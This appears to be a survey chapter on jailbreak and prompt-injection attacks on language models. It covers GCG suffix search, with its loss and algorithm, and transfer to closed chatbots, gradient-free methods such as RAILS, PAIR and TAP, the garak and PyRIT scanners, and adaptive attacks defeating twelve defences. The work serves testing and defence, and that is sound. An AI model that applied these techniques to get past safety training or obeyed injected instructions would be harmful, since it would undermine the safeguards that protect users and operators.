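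The next step came from research into what language models had already learned, not into attacks. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) automated the writing of prompts that would bring out this knowledge. At each step, it takes one position in the prompt, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. With such a prompt, the language model RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91.4% accuracy and no further training, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand. Many of the prompts read as nonsense, so a person would have been unlikely to think of them.

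### Doubts about text attacks in 2023

By 2023, developers were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and the existing text attacks rarely got past this training. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* argued that the attacks were too weak to show whether the training had worked, since they also missed most of the working adversarial inputs that brute force had found on GPT-2.

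The chat format was part of the difficulty. In earlier tests, the attacker controlled every token up to the model's output. A chat program adds a marker after the user's message to open the model's turn, and the attacker cannot change that marker. The position of the attack tokens within the message also mattered. ARCA, the stronger of the two attacks tested, got toxic output from LLaMA in 61% of cases when its tokens came after the user's question, but in only 2% when they came before it. LLaMA had no safety training, so successful alignment can't explain the 2% rate.

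The paper conjectured that a better text attack would succeed. Altered images had already produced harmful output every time, which proved that some embeddings would make the same kind of language model misbehave. This result didn't prove the conjecture, because an image can produce embeddings that don't correspond to any token, so there might have been no text with the same effect.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

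A month later, a team that included two of the same researchers published an attack that supported the conjecture. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a short run of tokens, called a suffix, that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request.

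The attack needs a loss that it can calculate for any suffix. Aiming for one complete harmful answer would be too narrow, since many different answers would do. GCG instead aims for a reply that opens by agreeing to the request, because a model that has started to comply usually continues. The loss is

L = −log p(opening | request + suffix),

where p is the probability that the model produces the whole opening. If an opening had three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, each given the ones before it, p would be 0.09 and the loss 2.41. The opening also has to restate the request. If the attack aimed only for a word of agreement, the suffix could achieve this by changing the subject to something harmless.

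Each step of the search works as follows.

1. The attack computes the gradient at every position in the suffix and predicts the effect of each possible token swap.
2. It shortlists the swaps with the best predictions at each position.
3. It draws a random sample from the shortlists and runs the model on each new prompt to measure the true loss.
4. It keeps the prompt with the lowest loss and starts again.

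GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in considering every position at each step instead of one chosen in advance. The table compares their success rates with the same number of model evaluations per step.

| Goal | Vicuna 7B: AutoPrompt / GCG | Llama 2 7B Chat: AutoPrompt / GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model output one exact harmful text | 25% / 88% | 3% / 57% |
| Find a separate suffix for each request | 95% / 99% | 45% / 56% |
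| Find one shared suffix and try it on new requests | 98% / 98% | 35% / 84% |

On Llama 2, GCG's shared suffix worked on 84% of new requests, compared with only 56% for suffixes made for individual requests. A perfect search for an individual suffix could always have chosen the shared one, so either the search often stopped far from the best suffix, or a low loss did not reliably predict whether the model would give a harmful answer. A failed run of GCG was therefore weak evidence that a model was robust.

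GCG also takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues point out that optimising a suffix of about 20 tokens takes 500 steps with 512 model evaluations each, or 256,000 in all. Only 500 of the calculations are gradients, and almost all the rest test candidate token swaps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 positions, there are 640,000 possible swaps at each step, so GCG tests fewer than one in a thousand. The image attacks on chat models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* needed at most 500 gradient steps and no candidate testing.

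### Transfer to closed chatbots in 2023

GCG needs the model's weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not release. Zou and colleagues therefore used transfer attacks, which were long familiar from image classifiers. They optimised suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and, in one run, also on two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They optimised each suffix to work on 25 requests at once, then tested the suffixes on 388 others.

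| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request, plus an instruction to open with agreement | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

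These results attracted wide attention because the attack used no feedback from the closed models during its search. But the highest figures, in the last row, are based on four attempts per request: the three optimised suffixes and a longer one made by joining them. For GPT-4, Zou and colleagues report 46.9% in their table but 53.6% in their text. The best single suffix worked 34.5% of the time on GPT-4, about 21 percentage points more often than a plain instruction to open with agreement. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful.

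Transfer worked best on GPT-3.5, possibly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT. If so, Vicuna resembled the surrogates that Papernot and colleagues trained on a target's labels, although its developers had not built it for an attack. Nearly every suffix failed on Claude 2, perhaps only because the surrogates matched it poorly.

In the run with four surrogate models, success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the surrogates kept falling slowly. The suffix was probably overfitting to the surrogates, as also happens with images.

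One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had still failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. A person who could only read the replies was therefore able to fix failures that the gradient search had left, although this doesn't separate the effect of the new wording from that of the suffix.

### Weak transfer to other models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer on 13 open models. They optimised three suffixes for each combination of surrogates that Zou and colleagues had used, and measured how much the suffixes raised the success rate above that of the plain requests. They judged success with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, whereas Zou and colleagues had sometimes looked for standard refusal phrases.

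The suffixes transferred to only some models. The average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained all three by preference optimisation, which adjusts a model towards replies that people or other models prefer. Suffixes also failed to transfer in either direction between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat.

Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies were much easier to attack than preference-trained ones, and GCG found working suffixes for them faster and more often. They still looked safe in ordinary tests. Meade and colleagues built one by training a base model partly on the replies of Llama 2 7B Chat, and it gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain unsafe requests, about as few as Llama 2 itself. Vicuna also learned to refuse only by imitation, so the surrogates used in 2023 were relatively easy targets.

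Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They draw few conclusions from either result, because OpenAI may have blocked such suffixes since 2023 and does not disclose what filters it uses with its models.

Poor surrogates cannot explain all of these failures, since GCG also did badly when Meade and colleagues ran it directly on preference-trained models. On Llama 2 13B Chat, it raised the success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points. When they optimised three suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions together, two of the three produced no harmful replies from either model. Results varied so much from run to run that one good suffix is weak evidence of how well the method usually works. Meade and colleagues call the preference-trained models "extremely hard to jailbreak", but note that working suffixes may still exist.

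### Success rates on larger models

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three open models of increasing size and judged the results in two ways. The first method counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrases. The second used GPT-4o to classify each reply as harmful or not.

| Model | Parameters | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
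|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | – | 4.0% |

The choice of judge changes the results for the two smaller models by about 30 percentage points. Many replies without a standard refusal were evidently harmless, so older results based on checking for refusal phrases are probably too high.

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack because their losses have more complicated shapes, but their experiment cannot establish this because the three models differ in more than size. Different companies trained them differently, and GPT-OSS also reasons in writing before it answers. The search tried about 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, or 20,000 evaluations, which is less than a twelfth of GCG's usual number, so GPT-OSS may be more robust or may just need a longer search.

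The attack also worked better against GPT-OSS on a set of harmful programming tasks, where GPT-4o judged it successful 12.3% of the time, about three times the rate for general harmful requests. Tan and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS is worse at recognising harmful intent in code.

### Searching without the gradient

GCG uses the gradient only for its shortlist. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) tested how much the gradient contributes, using an attack called RAILS that swaps tokens at random, measures the true loss of each new prompt, and keeps the best. The attacker needs only score-based access, because RAILS uses the model's logits but not its weights.

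They compared the methods on Llama 2 7B with suffixes of 20 tokens and about 250,000 evaluations each.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG | 45% ± 5 |
| RAILS with random swaps only | 42% ± 4 |
| RAILS with its new loss and selection step, one final prompt | 78% ± 3 |
| Full RAILS, several final prompts | 80% ± 2 |

Random swaps did about as well as swaps chosen with the gradient. The large improvement came from the way RAILS chooses its final prompt. A model may open with agreement, which lowers the loss, and then refuse, so the prompt with the lowest loss is not always the best one. RAILS saves the prompts it tries, picks some with a low loss and others from different stages of the search, and has a judge read the model's full replies to them. The new loss, which counts each word of the opening only if the model got the earlier words right, mattered much less, since removing it lowered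 success only from 80% to 77%.

The comparison doesn't show that the gradient is useless, because Nurlanov and colleagues did not give GCG the same selection step, which might have raised its success rate as much. They also tested only one model and allowed many evaluations, and a good shortlist should help more when the attacker can run only a few thousand. Still, it doesn't seem to matter much whether the gradient is exact. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one. The prediction can be inexact because the attack still uses the true loss to choose each swap.

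With several final prompts, RAILS reached its best reported result of 90.2% on Llama 2 7B Chat. Meade and colleagues had found that suffixes from other models almost never worked on the same model. The two tests differ in their requests, judges and number of attempts, and RAILS makes separate suffixes for each request. Even so, the earlier failures had more to do with the attack's limits than with the model's strength.

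Because RAILS doesn't use gradients, attackers can also choose from a wider range of surrogate models. GCG can generally combine gradients from several models only if they share a vocabulary, because each gradient entry refers to a particular token. RAILS only adds up losses, so it can combine models that divide text into tokens differently. Nurlanov and colleagues report that transferred RAILS prompts succeeded 82.9% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 53.5% for GCG. The rates were 51.2% and 12.5% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 22.0% and 19.5% on GPT-4 Turbo.

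These figures favour RAILS somewhat, because it could send up to 20 prompts for each request and the reported rates don't all come from the same surrogates. The combination that reached 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo, and the 22.0% came from a different combination. An attacker who could not measure success on the target wouldn't know which combination to use. Longer suffixes worked better on the surrogate but transferred worse than shorter ones, which again suggests that the search can overfit.

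An attacker cannot run RAILS or *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) directly on a chatbot that returns only text, so both methods have to rely on transfer. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* uses a text-generating diffusion model to propose more readable prompts, but it requires the target's log-probabilities to choose between them.

### Stronger gradient attacks in 2026

Nasr and colleagues still called gradient attacks on language models unreliable in 2025, but the methods have since improved. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents such as Claude Code wrote new attack algorithms, tested them, and used the results to write better ones. The agents started from a library of more than 30 earlier methods, most based on gradients. Every method had the same computing budget and full access to the target's weights.

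One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best earlier method, an improved version of GCG, got it to label 47.5% of 40 harmful requests safe. The best new methods from two separate runs reached 75% and 80%. The researchers picked each from about 100 candidates by its score on the same 40 requests, which probably inflates the figures, though hardly enough to explain the whole gap.

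The other main test was a prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in data. The best new method succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. The agents had developed the new method on the task of forcing three unrelated models of about 7 billion parameters to output random tokens, so they had not fitted it to this target. Each attack still used the target's own gradients, so this was not a transfer attack.

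Some of the earlier methods searched without gradients, but the strongest baseline on the OpenAI model was an improved GCG. This is some evidence that gradients help when computing time is limited, although the RAILS comparison might suggest otherwise. But the agents made most of their progress by recombining parts of existing attacks and tuning the settings, and their few new ideas mainly helped a stuck search escape. *Claudini* does not compare the new algorithms with versions that choose swaps at random, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the gradient.

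## Prompt-only scanners for language model endpoints, 2023 to 2026

Most people who test a deployed chatbot can only send it prompts, read the replies and decide which ones count as failures. From 2023, developers automated this work with scanners, which send a library of test prompts to an endpoint (the address where a service accepts requests) and grade the replies. Two of the most widely used are NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit).

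### Why text became the common interface

The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their models' weights private but offer APIs that return text, so a tool that needs only text can test almost any of these models.

The testers were changing too. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *garak* that many security teams have little experience of building or training AI systems. Such teams could use ART to test image classifiers, but for language models they depended on code published with research papers, which often needed major changes before it would run on another system. Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a network scanner used by security staff. Nmap sends packets and analyses the responses, and garak does the same with prompts and replies. A team can easily rerun a scan whenever a provider updates its model.

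Some APIs return log-probabilities along with the text, which gives the tester score-based access. Suppose the probability that a model begins its reply by agreeing is 0.0001, and a small change to the prompt raises it to 0.001. A tester who reads only the replies will almost certainly see a refusal both times, and would need thousands of replies to notice the improvement. If the API also returns the log-probability of the agreeing word, two queries are enough to see it rise from −9.2 to −6.9. Random search depends on such comparisons, because the attacker has to know which of two failed prompts came closer. RAILS works this way, and garak's documentation describes a 2024 jailbreak method by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion that also finds suffixes by random search.

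A provider can prevent this kind of search by withholding log-probabilities, or weaken it by returning them only for the few most likely tokens, which will rarely include a word with a probability of 0.0001. Either restriction also affects honest developers who use the scores to judge how confident a model is. Availability varies by provider and model, so a tester has to check each one. Most scanners would not use the scores anyway. garak, for example, can connect to anything that turns an input into text, and its ordinary probes use only that text.

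### One garak run, step by step

Suppose a company wants to use garak to test whether its customer-service bot will reveal confidential instructions. The tester adds a dummy password to the bot's hidden instructions and tells the bot not to disclose it. Any reply that contains the password is a failure, but the leak does no harm because the password opens nothing.

1. The tester connects garak to the bot through a generator. garak has ready-made generators for OpenAI, Cohere, Hugging Face and other services, and a general one for web APIs.
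2. garak loads one or more probes. A probe is a set of prompts, or a program that produces them, aimed at a single kind of weakness. Here the tester writes a probe that asks for the password in many different ways.
3. If the tester has chosen a buff, garak uses it to alter the prompts, for example by putting them in lower case, paraphrasing them, or translating them into another language and back.
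4. garak sends each prompt, several times if the tester wants, and records the replies.
5. A detector grades each reply. In this case it only has to search for the password.
6. garak writes a full record of the prompts, replies and grades, a "hit log" containing only the failures, and a summary that opens in a web browser.

A component called the harness runs these steps in order. According to garak's documentation, it takes the probes one at a time by default and looks up the detectors for each.

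The dummy password makes grading easy because a long made-up string won't appear in a reply by chance, so false alarms are almost impossible. But the detector searches for the exact string, so it misses the leak if the bot spells out the password with spaces between the letters.

Many of garak's built-in probes test for failures that are harder to recognise, such as toxic text or misleading claims, which garak detects with trained classifiers. Other detectors check the reply against outside sources. For example, one probe tests whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist, since a criminal could publish malware under an invented name. Its detector looks up each name in a public package index.

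garak's *Reporting* explains that the summary gives every result two grades from 1 to 5. One is based on the failure rate and the other on how the target compares with recently tested models. A target that fails about as often as the others gets an average relative grade, even if they all fail often. When garak combines several grades, it keeps the worst one, so a serious failure still shows when other results are good.

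### PyRIT's conversations

PyRIT has much the same parts under different names.

| Task | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the system | Generator | Target |
| Supply the prompts | Probe | Dataset or attacker model |
| Rewrite the prompts | Buff | Converter |
| Grade the replies | Detector | Scorer |
| Control the sequence | Harness | Attack, formerly "orchestrator" |
| Keep the record | Report files | Memory, a database |

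Garak and PyRIT differ mainly in what they do after grading. In most garak runs, the grade goes into the report and doesn't change the next prompt. In PyRIT, the scorer can pass its result back to the attack, which uses it to decide what to send next. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) describe the scorer as deciding both whether the attack has succeeded and whether the conversation should continue.

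In the password test, PyRIT would give an attacker model the objective of getting the bot to state the password. Suppose the bot refuses the opening message but mentions that staff use a password for refunds. The scorer marks the objective as unmet, and the attacker model uses the reply to generate a new message about refunds. The loop continues until the password appears or the conversation reaches its limit. A fixed list of prompts could not have followed up on the remark about refunds.

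PyRIT can target systems other than chatbots. Microsoft describes a prompt injection test with two targets, a storage account and a chatbot that reads from it. PyRIT saves a document in the account, then checks how the chatbot behaves after reading it. Converters and scorers can also call language models, so one attack may use several models.

Brokman and colleagues found PyRIT the most customisable of the four scanners they compared, but it required testers to write many prompts, while garak had the widest range of ready-made tests. The two tools also overlap. garak has a probe in which a specially trained model holds a conversation with the target, and version 1.0.0 of PyRIT added techniques from garak, according to *PyRIT*, an assessment of the tool by the consultancy Rubinlake.

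### What a probe learns from a refusal

Stored prompts are fixed texts, often copies of jailbreaks that once worked on some other model. The scanner sends the next prompt on the list whatever the reply, so a team can run the same list before and after changing a bot and see whether the results get worse. But the lists are public, so developers can train a model to refuse these particular prompts. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a set plan can make an audit "brittle" and covers little of what an attacker might type.

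Programmatic rewrites apply a rule to a prompt, such as translating it or encoding it in Base64, which represents text as a string of letters and digits. The program doesn't read the replies either, but the tester can compare them. If the bot protects the password in English but reveals it in Welsh, its training to refuse evidently doesn't transfer well between languages, and the tester can try others next. Rewrites also multiply the number of queries, since applying ten rewrites to each of 200 prompts adds 2,000.

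Fuzzers test software by sending it many altered inputs. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreak fuzzers that start from a set of templates and keep altering the successful ones. These fuzzers use the fact that a prompt worked, but not the text of the target's refusals.

In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a 2023 method, an attacker language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's answer. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tries several revisions at each stage and drops the unpromising ones to save queries. Neither method needs the target's weights, gradients or log-probabilities.

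Like the gradient in GCG, the target's reply therefore suggests what to change next, but much less precisely. The gradient gives a number for every possible token swap, while a refusal gives at most a hint that another model has to interpret. If the target always refuses with the same sentence, the refusal shows the attacker model only that the attempt failed, which is no more information than decision-based access would provide.

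Query budgets also limit how much an attacker can learn. Chen, Meng and colleagues criticize many published attacks for allowing hundreds of queries when providers limit request rates, charge for use and may suspend accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks. Their method saves queries by using an open model as a surrogate to estimate which parts of a prompt lead to refusal, and concentrates on those. They report success on 84% of requests to GPT-4o with a budget of 25 queries.

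The method assumes that different models refuse for similar reasons. To test this, Chen, Meng and colleagues computed a refusal score from each model's internal state for a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The scores ranked the requests similarly, with correlations of about 0.9 between most pairs of models. But scores from any two models that refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones will correlate strongly. If the two groups were equal in size and every harmful request ranked above every harmless one, the correlation would be 0.75 even if the order within each group were random. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence of similar rankings within each group than they appear, although the attack's results show that the surrogate's estimates can be useful.

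### Gradient-based suffixes in garak and PyRIT

Both tools can still generate new suffixes with GCG, but neither does so in an ordinary scan.

garak's documentation, as of mid-2026, lists two GCG probes. One runs the gradient search, with 500 steps by default, but garak leaves it out of a scan unless the tester asks for it. The other, which is on by default, attaches 13 stored suffixes to two fixed requests and sends the resulting 26 prompts.

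garak treats the method of Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion in a similar way. The original attack could search for a suffix or reuse one that had worked on another model. garak's version combines a paraphrase of the published template with suffixes computed in advance, and performs no search. The probe has "adaptive attacks" in its name, but it sends every target the same prompts.

PyRIT keeps GCG in a separate module. Microsoft's *Auxiliary Attacks* places it outside the tool's core functions and suggests that testers might run it before other attacks. *Generating GCG Suffixes Using Azure Machine Learning*, also from Microsoft, includes results from May 2026. It labels the module experimental and warns that its commands may change in any release. Its small example runs GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat. Microsoft recommends a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory and says that even this example takes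 about 20 to 30 minutes.

With either tool, using a GCG suffix against a closed chatbot is a transfer attack. *Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG)*, from the developers of Promptfoo, another scanner, gives a success rate of about 2% for generated suffixes on models like GPT-3.5 Turbo and recommends the method for research, not routine testing.

Passing garak's stored-suffix tests is very weak evidence that a model would resist suffixes an attacker might find by searching on that model or a close relative, because garak reuses the same 13 suffixes for every target. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that Liquid AI's model LFM2-24B-A2B passed all 26 of these tests, for a score of 100. Even if the 26 prompts had been independent random samples of possible suffix attacks, this result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11% at the 95% confidence level.

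### False alarms and missed failures

The accuracy of a scanner's results depends on its detectors. Suppose a scan collects 1,000 replies, of which 20 are real failures. The detector catches 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 18 real failures and 49 of the 980 acceptable replies. The report shows 67 failures, or 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies are false alarms. In a scan of the same size, a bot that never failed would still have about 50 replies flagged.

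The simplest remedy is to read the 67 flagged replies, which the hit log makes easy. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the two missed failures among the other 933 replies. A tester who knows the detector's error rates can also correct the measured rate. The true rate is the measured rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, which here is (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02.

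garak's confidence intervals take detector errors into account if its developers have measured them. Otherwise they assume a perfect detector. In this example, the resulting 95% interval would run from about 5.2% to 8.2% and exclude the true rate of 2%. More prompts would only make the interval narrower around the wrong value.

A detector's test score can overstate how well it will work in use. According to its *Detector Quality Metrics*, garak ranks detectors mainly by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged replies that are real failures) with recall (another name for sensitivity). In the example, precision is 18/67, or 27%, and F1 is 0.41, which garak rates "moderate". If the same detector, with the same error rates, graded 500 failures and 500 acceptable replies, it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag 25, giving an F1 of 0.92, or "excellent". A good F1 on test data with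 many failures is therefore weak evidence of how the detector will do on a well-defended bot, where failures are rare. Some detectors have no score because garak's developers have not evaluated them.

Testing a prompt several times makes a false alarm on that prompt more likely. garak reports hit@k, the estimated share of prompts for which at least one of k replies is a failure. This reflects an attacker's ability to keep trying, but replies that the detector wrongly flags can also raise it. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of five acceptable replies for about 23% of prompts (1 − 0.95⁵).

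### The 2024 comparison of four scanners

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu measured how often scanners make these mistakes. They compared garak and PyRIT with Giskard, which tailors its tests to a description of the target, and Meta's CyberSecEval, which mainly looks for insecure or malicious code. They ran about 5,000 prompts against four language models, then labelled over 1,000 replies by hand to check the scanners' grades. The table shows the success rates the scanners reported for their own jailbreak prompts.

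| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

GPT-4o's failure rate was 55% in garak's tests and 8% in Giskard's. PyRIT found the most failures in Mistral Small, while the other three scanners found the most in Command R. The failure rate a scanner reports depends on its prompts and detectors as well as on the model, so a buyer cannot compare models tested with different scanners.

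The hand labels showed substantial errors in all four tools. The highest error rate in identifying successful attacks was 37%, for garak's detectors. Scanners that used language models as judges generally did better than those that matched words or patterns, but neither kind was consistently reliable.

Some of the mistakes were simple. Giskard classified a reply as acceptable because it contained the word "unethical", which its rule treated as a sign of refusal, but the reply was an offer to write unethical content. garak missed a successful attack because it checked for a colon after a certain name, and the reply had none.

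The language-model judges made less predictable mistakes. In one case, a target refused a request and then complied with it in the same reply. The judge flagged the harmful information but passed the whole reply because it included a refusal. In another case, Giskard generated a requirement that the bot offer users a way to report problems, although the tester had described the bot as working independently of outside systems. Giskard then marked a proper refusal as a failure because it didn't offer a way to report problems.

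Brokman and colleagues conclude that garak had the most effective attacks, but they measured effectiveness with each scanner's own grades. garak's lead may therefore come partly from its less reliable detectors.

They also propose that regulators set a minimum scanner accuracy for each category of attack, and that a scanner below that minimum not count as a test for that category. They used scanner versions from the second half of 2024, and garak has since started publishing its detectors' error rates, so the 37% figure may no longer apply.

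### Agents that choose the attack

With garak and PyRIT, the tester usually decides which attacks to run. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) argue that this choice has become harder as the number of attacks has grown. Testers have to learn each tool's settings, combine attacks with rewrites and scorers, and start again when a combination fails. Dheekonda had worked on both Counterfit and PyRIT.

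Their solution is an agent, a language model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools. The tester describes the goal in ordinary language. The agent then chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways to transform a prompt and 130 scorers, runs the combination and reports the results. The tester can ask it to try another attack or to focus on areas where attacks partly succeeded. The tool can also run adversarial-example attacks on image classifiers, which usually requires a separate library.

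Dheekonda and colleagues' agent mainly selects and combines known methods, many of which need only an API. In *Claudini*, by contrast, the agents had access to the target's weights and invented new search algorithms.

Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85% in a test on Meta's Llama Scout, using TAP and prompt transforms without human-written code. They also claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours. All three work for Dreadnode, which makes the agent, so an independent test would be more convincing. The time saved may be easier to believe than the success rate, since automating the setup clearly removes work, while the success rate depends on how many attempts the agent made and how accurately it graded them.

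Accurate grading matters more when an agent chooses the attacks, because an agent that keeps trying until a scorer reports success gives the scorer more chances to be wrong. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 20 independent attempts at each goal, the scorer would report at least one success for about 64% of goals, even if the target never failed. The agent could also learn to produce replies that satisfy the scorer without being harmful. Dreadnode's software includes a step for human review of the findings, which a careful tester would use before reporting a success rate.

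An agent may also choose different attacks each time it runs, so if a bot does better after an update, the update may have helped or the agent may have chosen weaker attacks. A team that uses an agent to look for new failures can save the prompts that worked and resend them after each update as a stored-prompt test for that bot.

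## How much attack strength was lost without gradients

A tester who moves from a model's weights to its API loses access to gradients. One who then relies on a scanner's stored prompts also stops adapting the attack to each defence. These losses are separate because an attacker can adapt without gradients, or use gradients but run the same standard attack on every defence.

Stored prompts lack two kinds of adaptation found in other attacks. GCG, HopSkipJump and PAIR use feedback from the target to choose the next input. Attackers can also redesign an attack once they know how a defence works, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018.

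On image models, attackers without gradients mostly just needed more queries. HopSkipJump roughly matched Carlini-Wagner on small images after several thousand queries, though not on ImageNet. Few experiments on language models vary only the attacker's access, so any estimate of the loss has to combine several imperfect comparisons. These comparisons suggest that failing to adapt weakens an attack much more than lacking gradients does, at least when the attack works through the prompt.

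### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. The team had four kinds of attack to choose from:

- Gradient search, using GCG as its developers published it.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacker language model writes a prompt, sees the reply and a score, and tries again. Each session allows five attempts, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts that scored well.
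- Search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising texts from a pool of candidates and a second model grades their progress from 1 to 10. The search could send up to 800 queries in each test case.
- People, over 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles messages, files and bookings. The attacker hides instructions in the data the agent reads. The table shows the main results of the automated attacks.

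| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted data | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | Gradient search | 96% |
| RPO | As above | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
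| StruQ | As above | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | As above | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector looks for attacks | Search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | As above | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 76% to 95% |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, needs a different measure because the attacker has to make the model do another task well. An attack using reinforcement learning got the model to do that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

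AgentDojo's fixed injection text had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while the search succeeded over 95% of the time. Neither used gradients, so the increase came from adapting the attack. But the results for individual models show that 1% is an unusually low starting point.

| Model | Fixed text, no defence | Search, no defence | Fixed text, Spotlighting | Search, Spotlighting |
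|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5% | 96% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 0% | 47% |

The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to a model whose developers had already trained it to ignore injected instructions. GPT-5 Mini was the hardest target, and the search broke it less than half the time with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise this figure, but they did not test it. A tester with only the fixed text would have found no weakness in GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded in three-quarters of cases without any defence, and those successes typically took about 58 queries.

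Against the MELON defence on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker model had no information about the defence and 95% of the time when it had the details. The attacker had the same access to the target's outputs in both tests. MELON runs the agent once as normal and once with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the data. Given the details of this check, the attacker model soon found injections that made the agent act differently in the two runs.

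### What the comparison says about gradients

Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, RPO, and reinforcement learning did slightly better against it. But the reinforcement-learning attack also used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the target model, which the attacker calculates from log-probabilities. The attack therefore relied on score-based access and would not run in the same form on a chatbot that returns only text. The result suggests that attackers lost little by replacing gradients with scores against one weak defence, but it doesn't show what happens when they have no scores either.

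The search depended less on scores and mostly used the target's replies and the second model's grades, although for the detectors it also received confidence values. The competitors got no scores from the target, but they could see the agent's reasoning and actions and whether the attack had worked.

People still did best overall. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both groups attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, since up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Still, their combined results show that these systems were not safe from determined attackers who had no access to scores or gradients.

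Nasr and colleagues say gradient attacks on text are unreliable because the space of possible prompts is huge and small changes in wording have unpredictable effects. They generally recommend attacks that work directly on the wording, though they consider their own automated attacks less reliable than PGD is on images.

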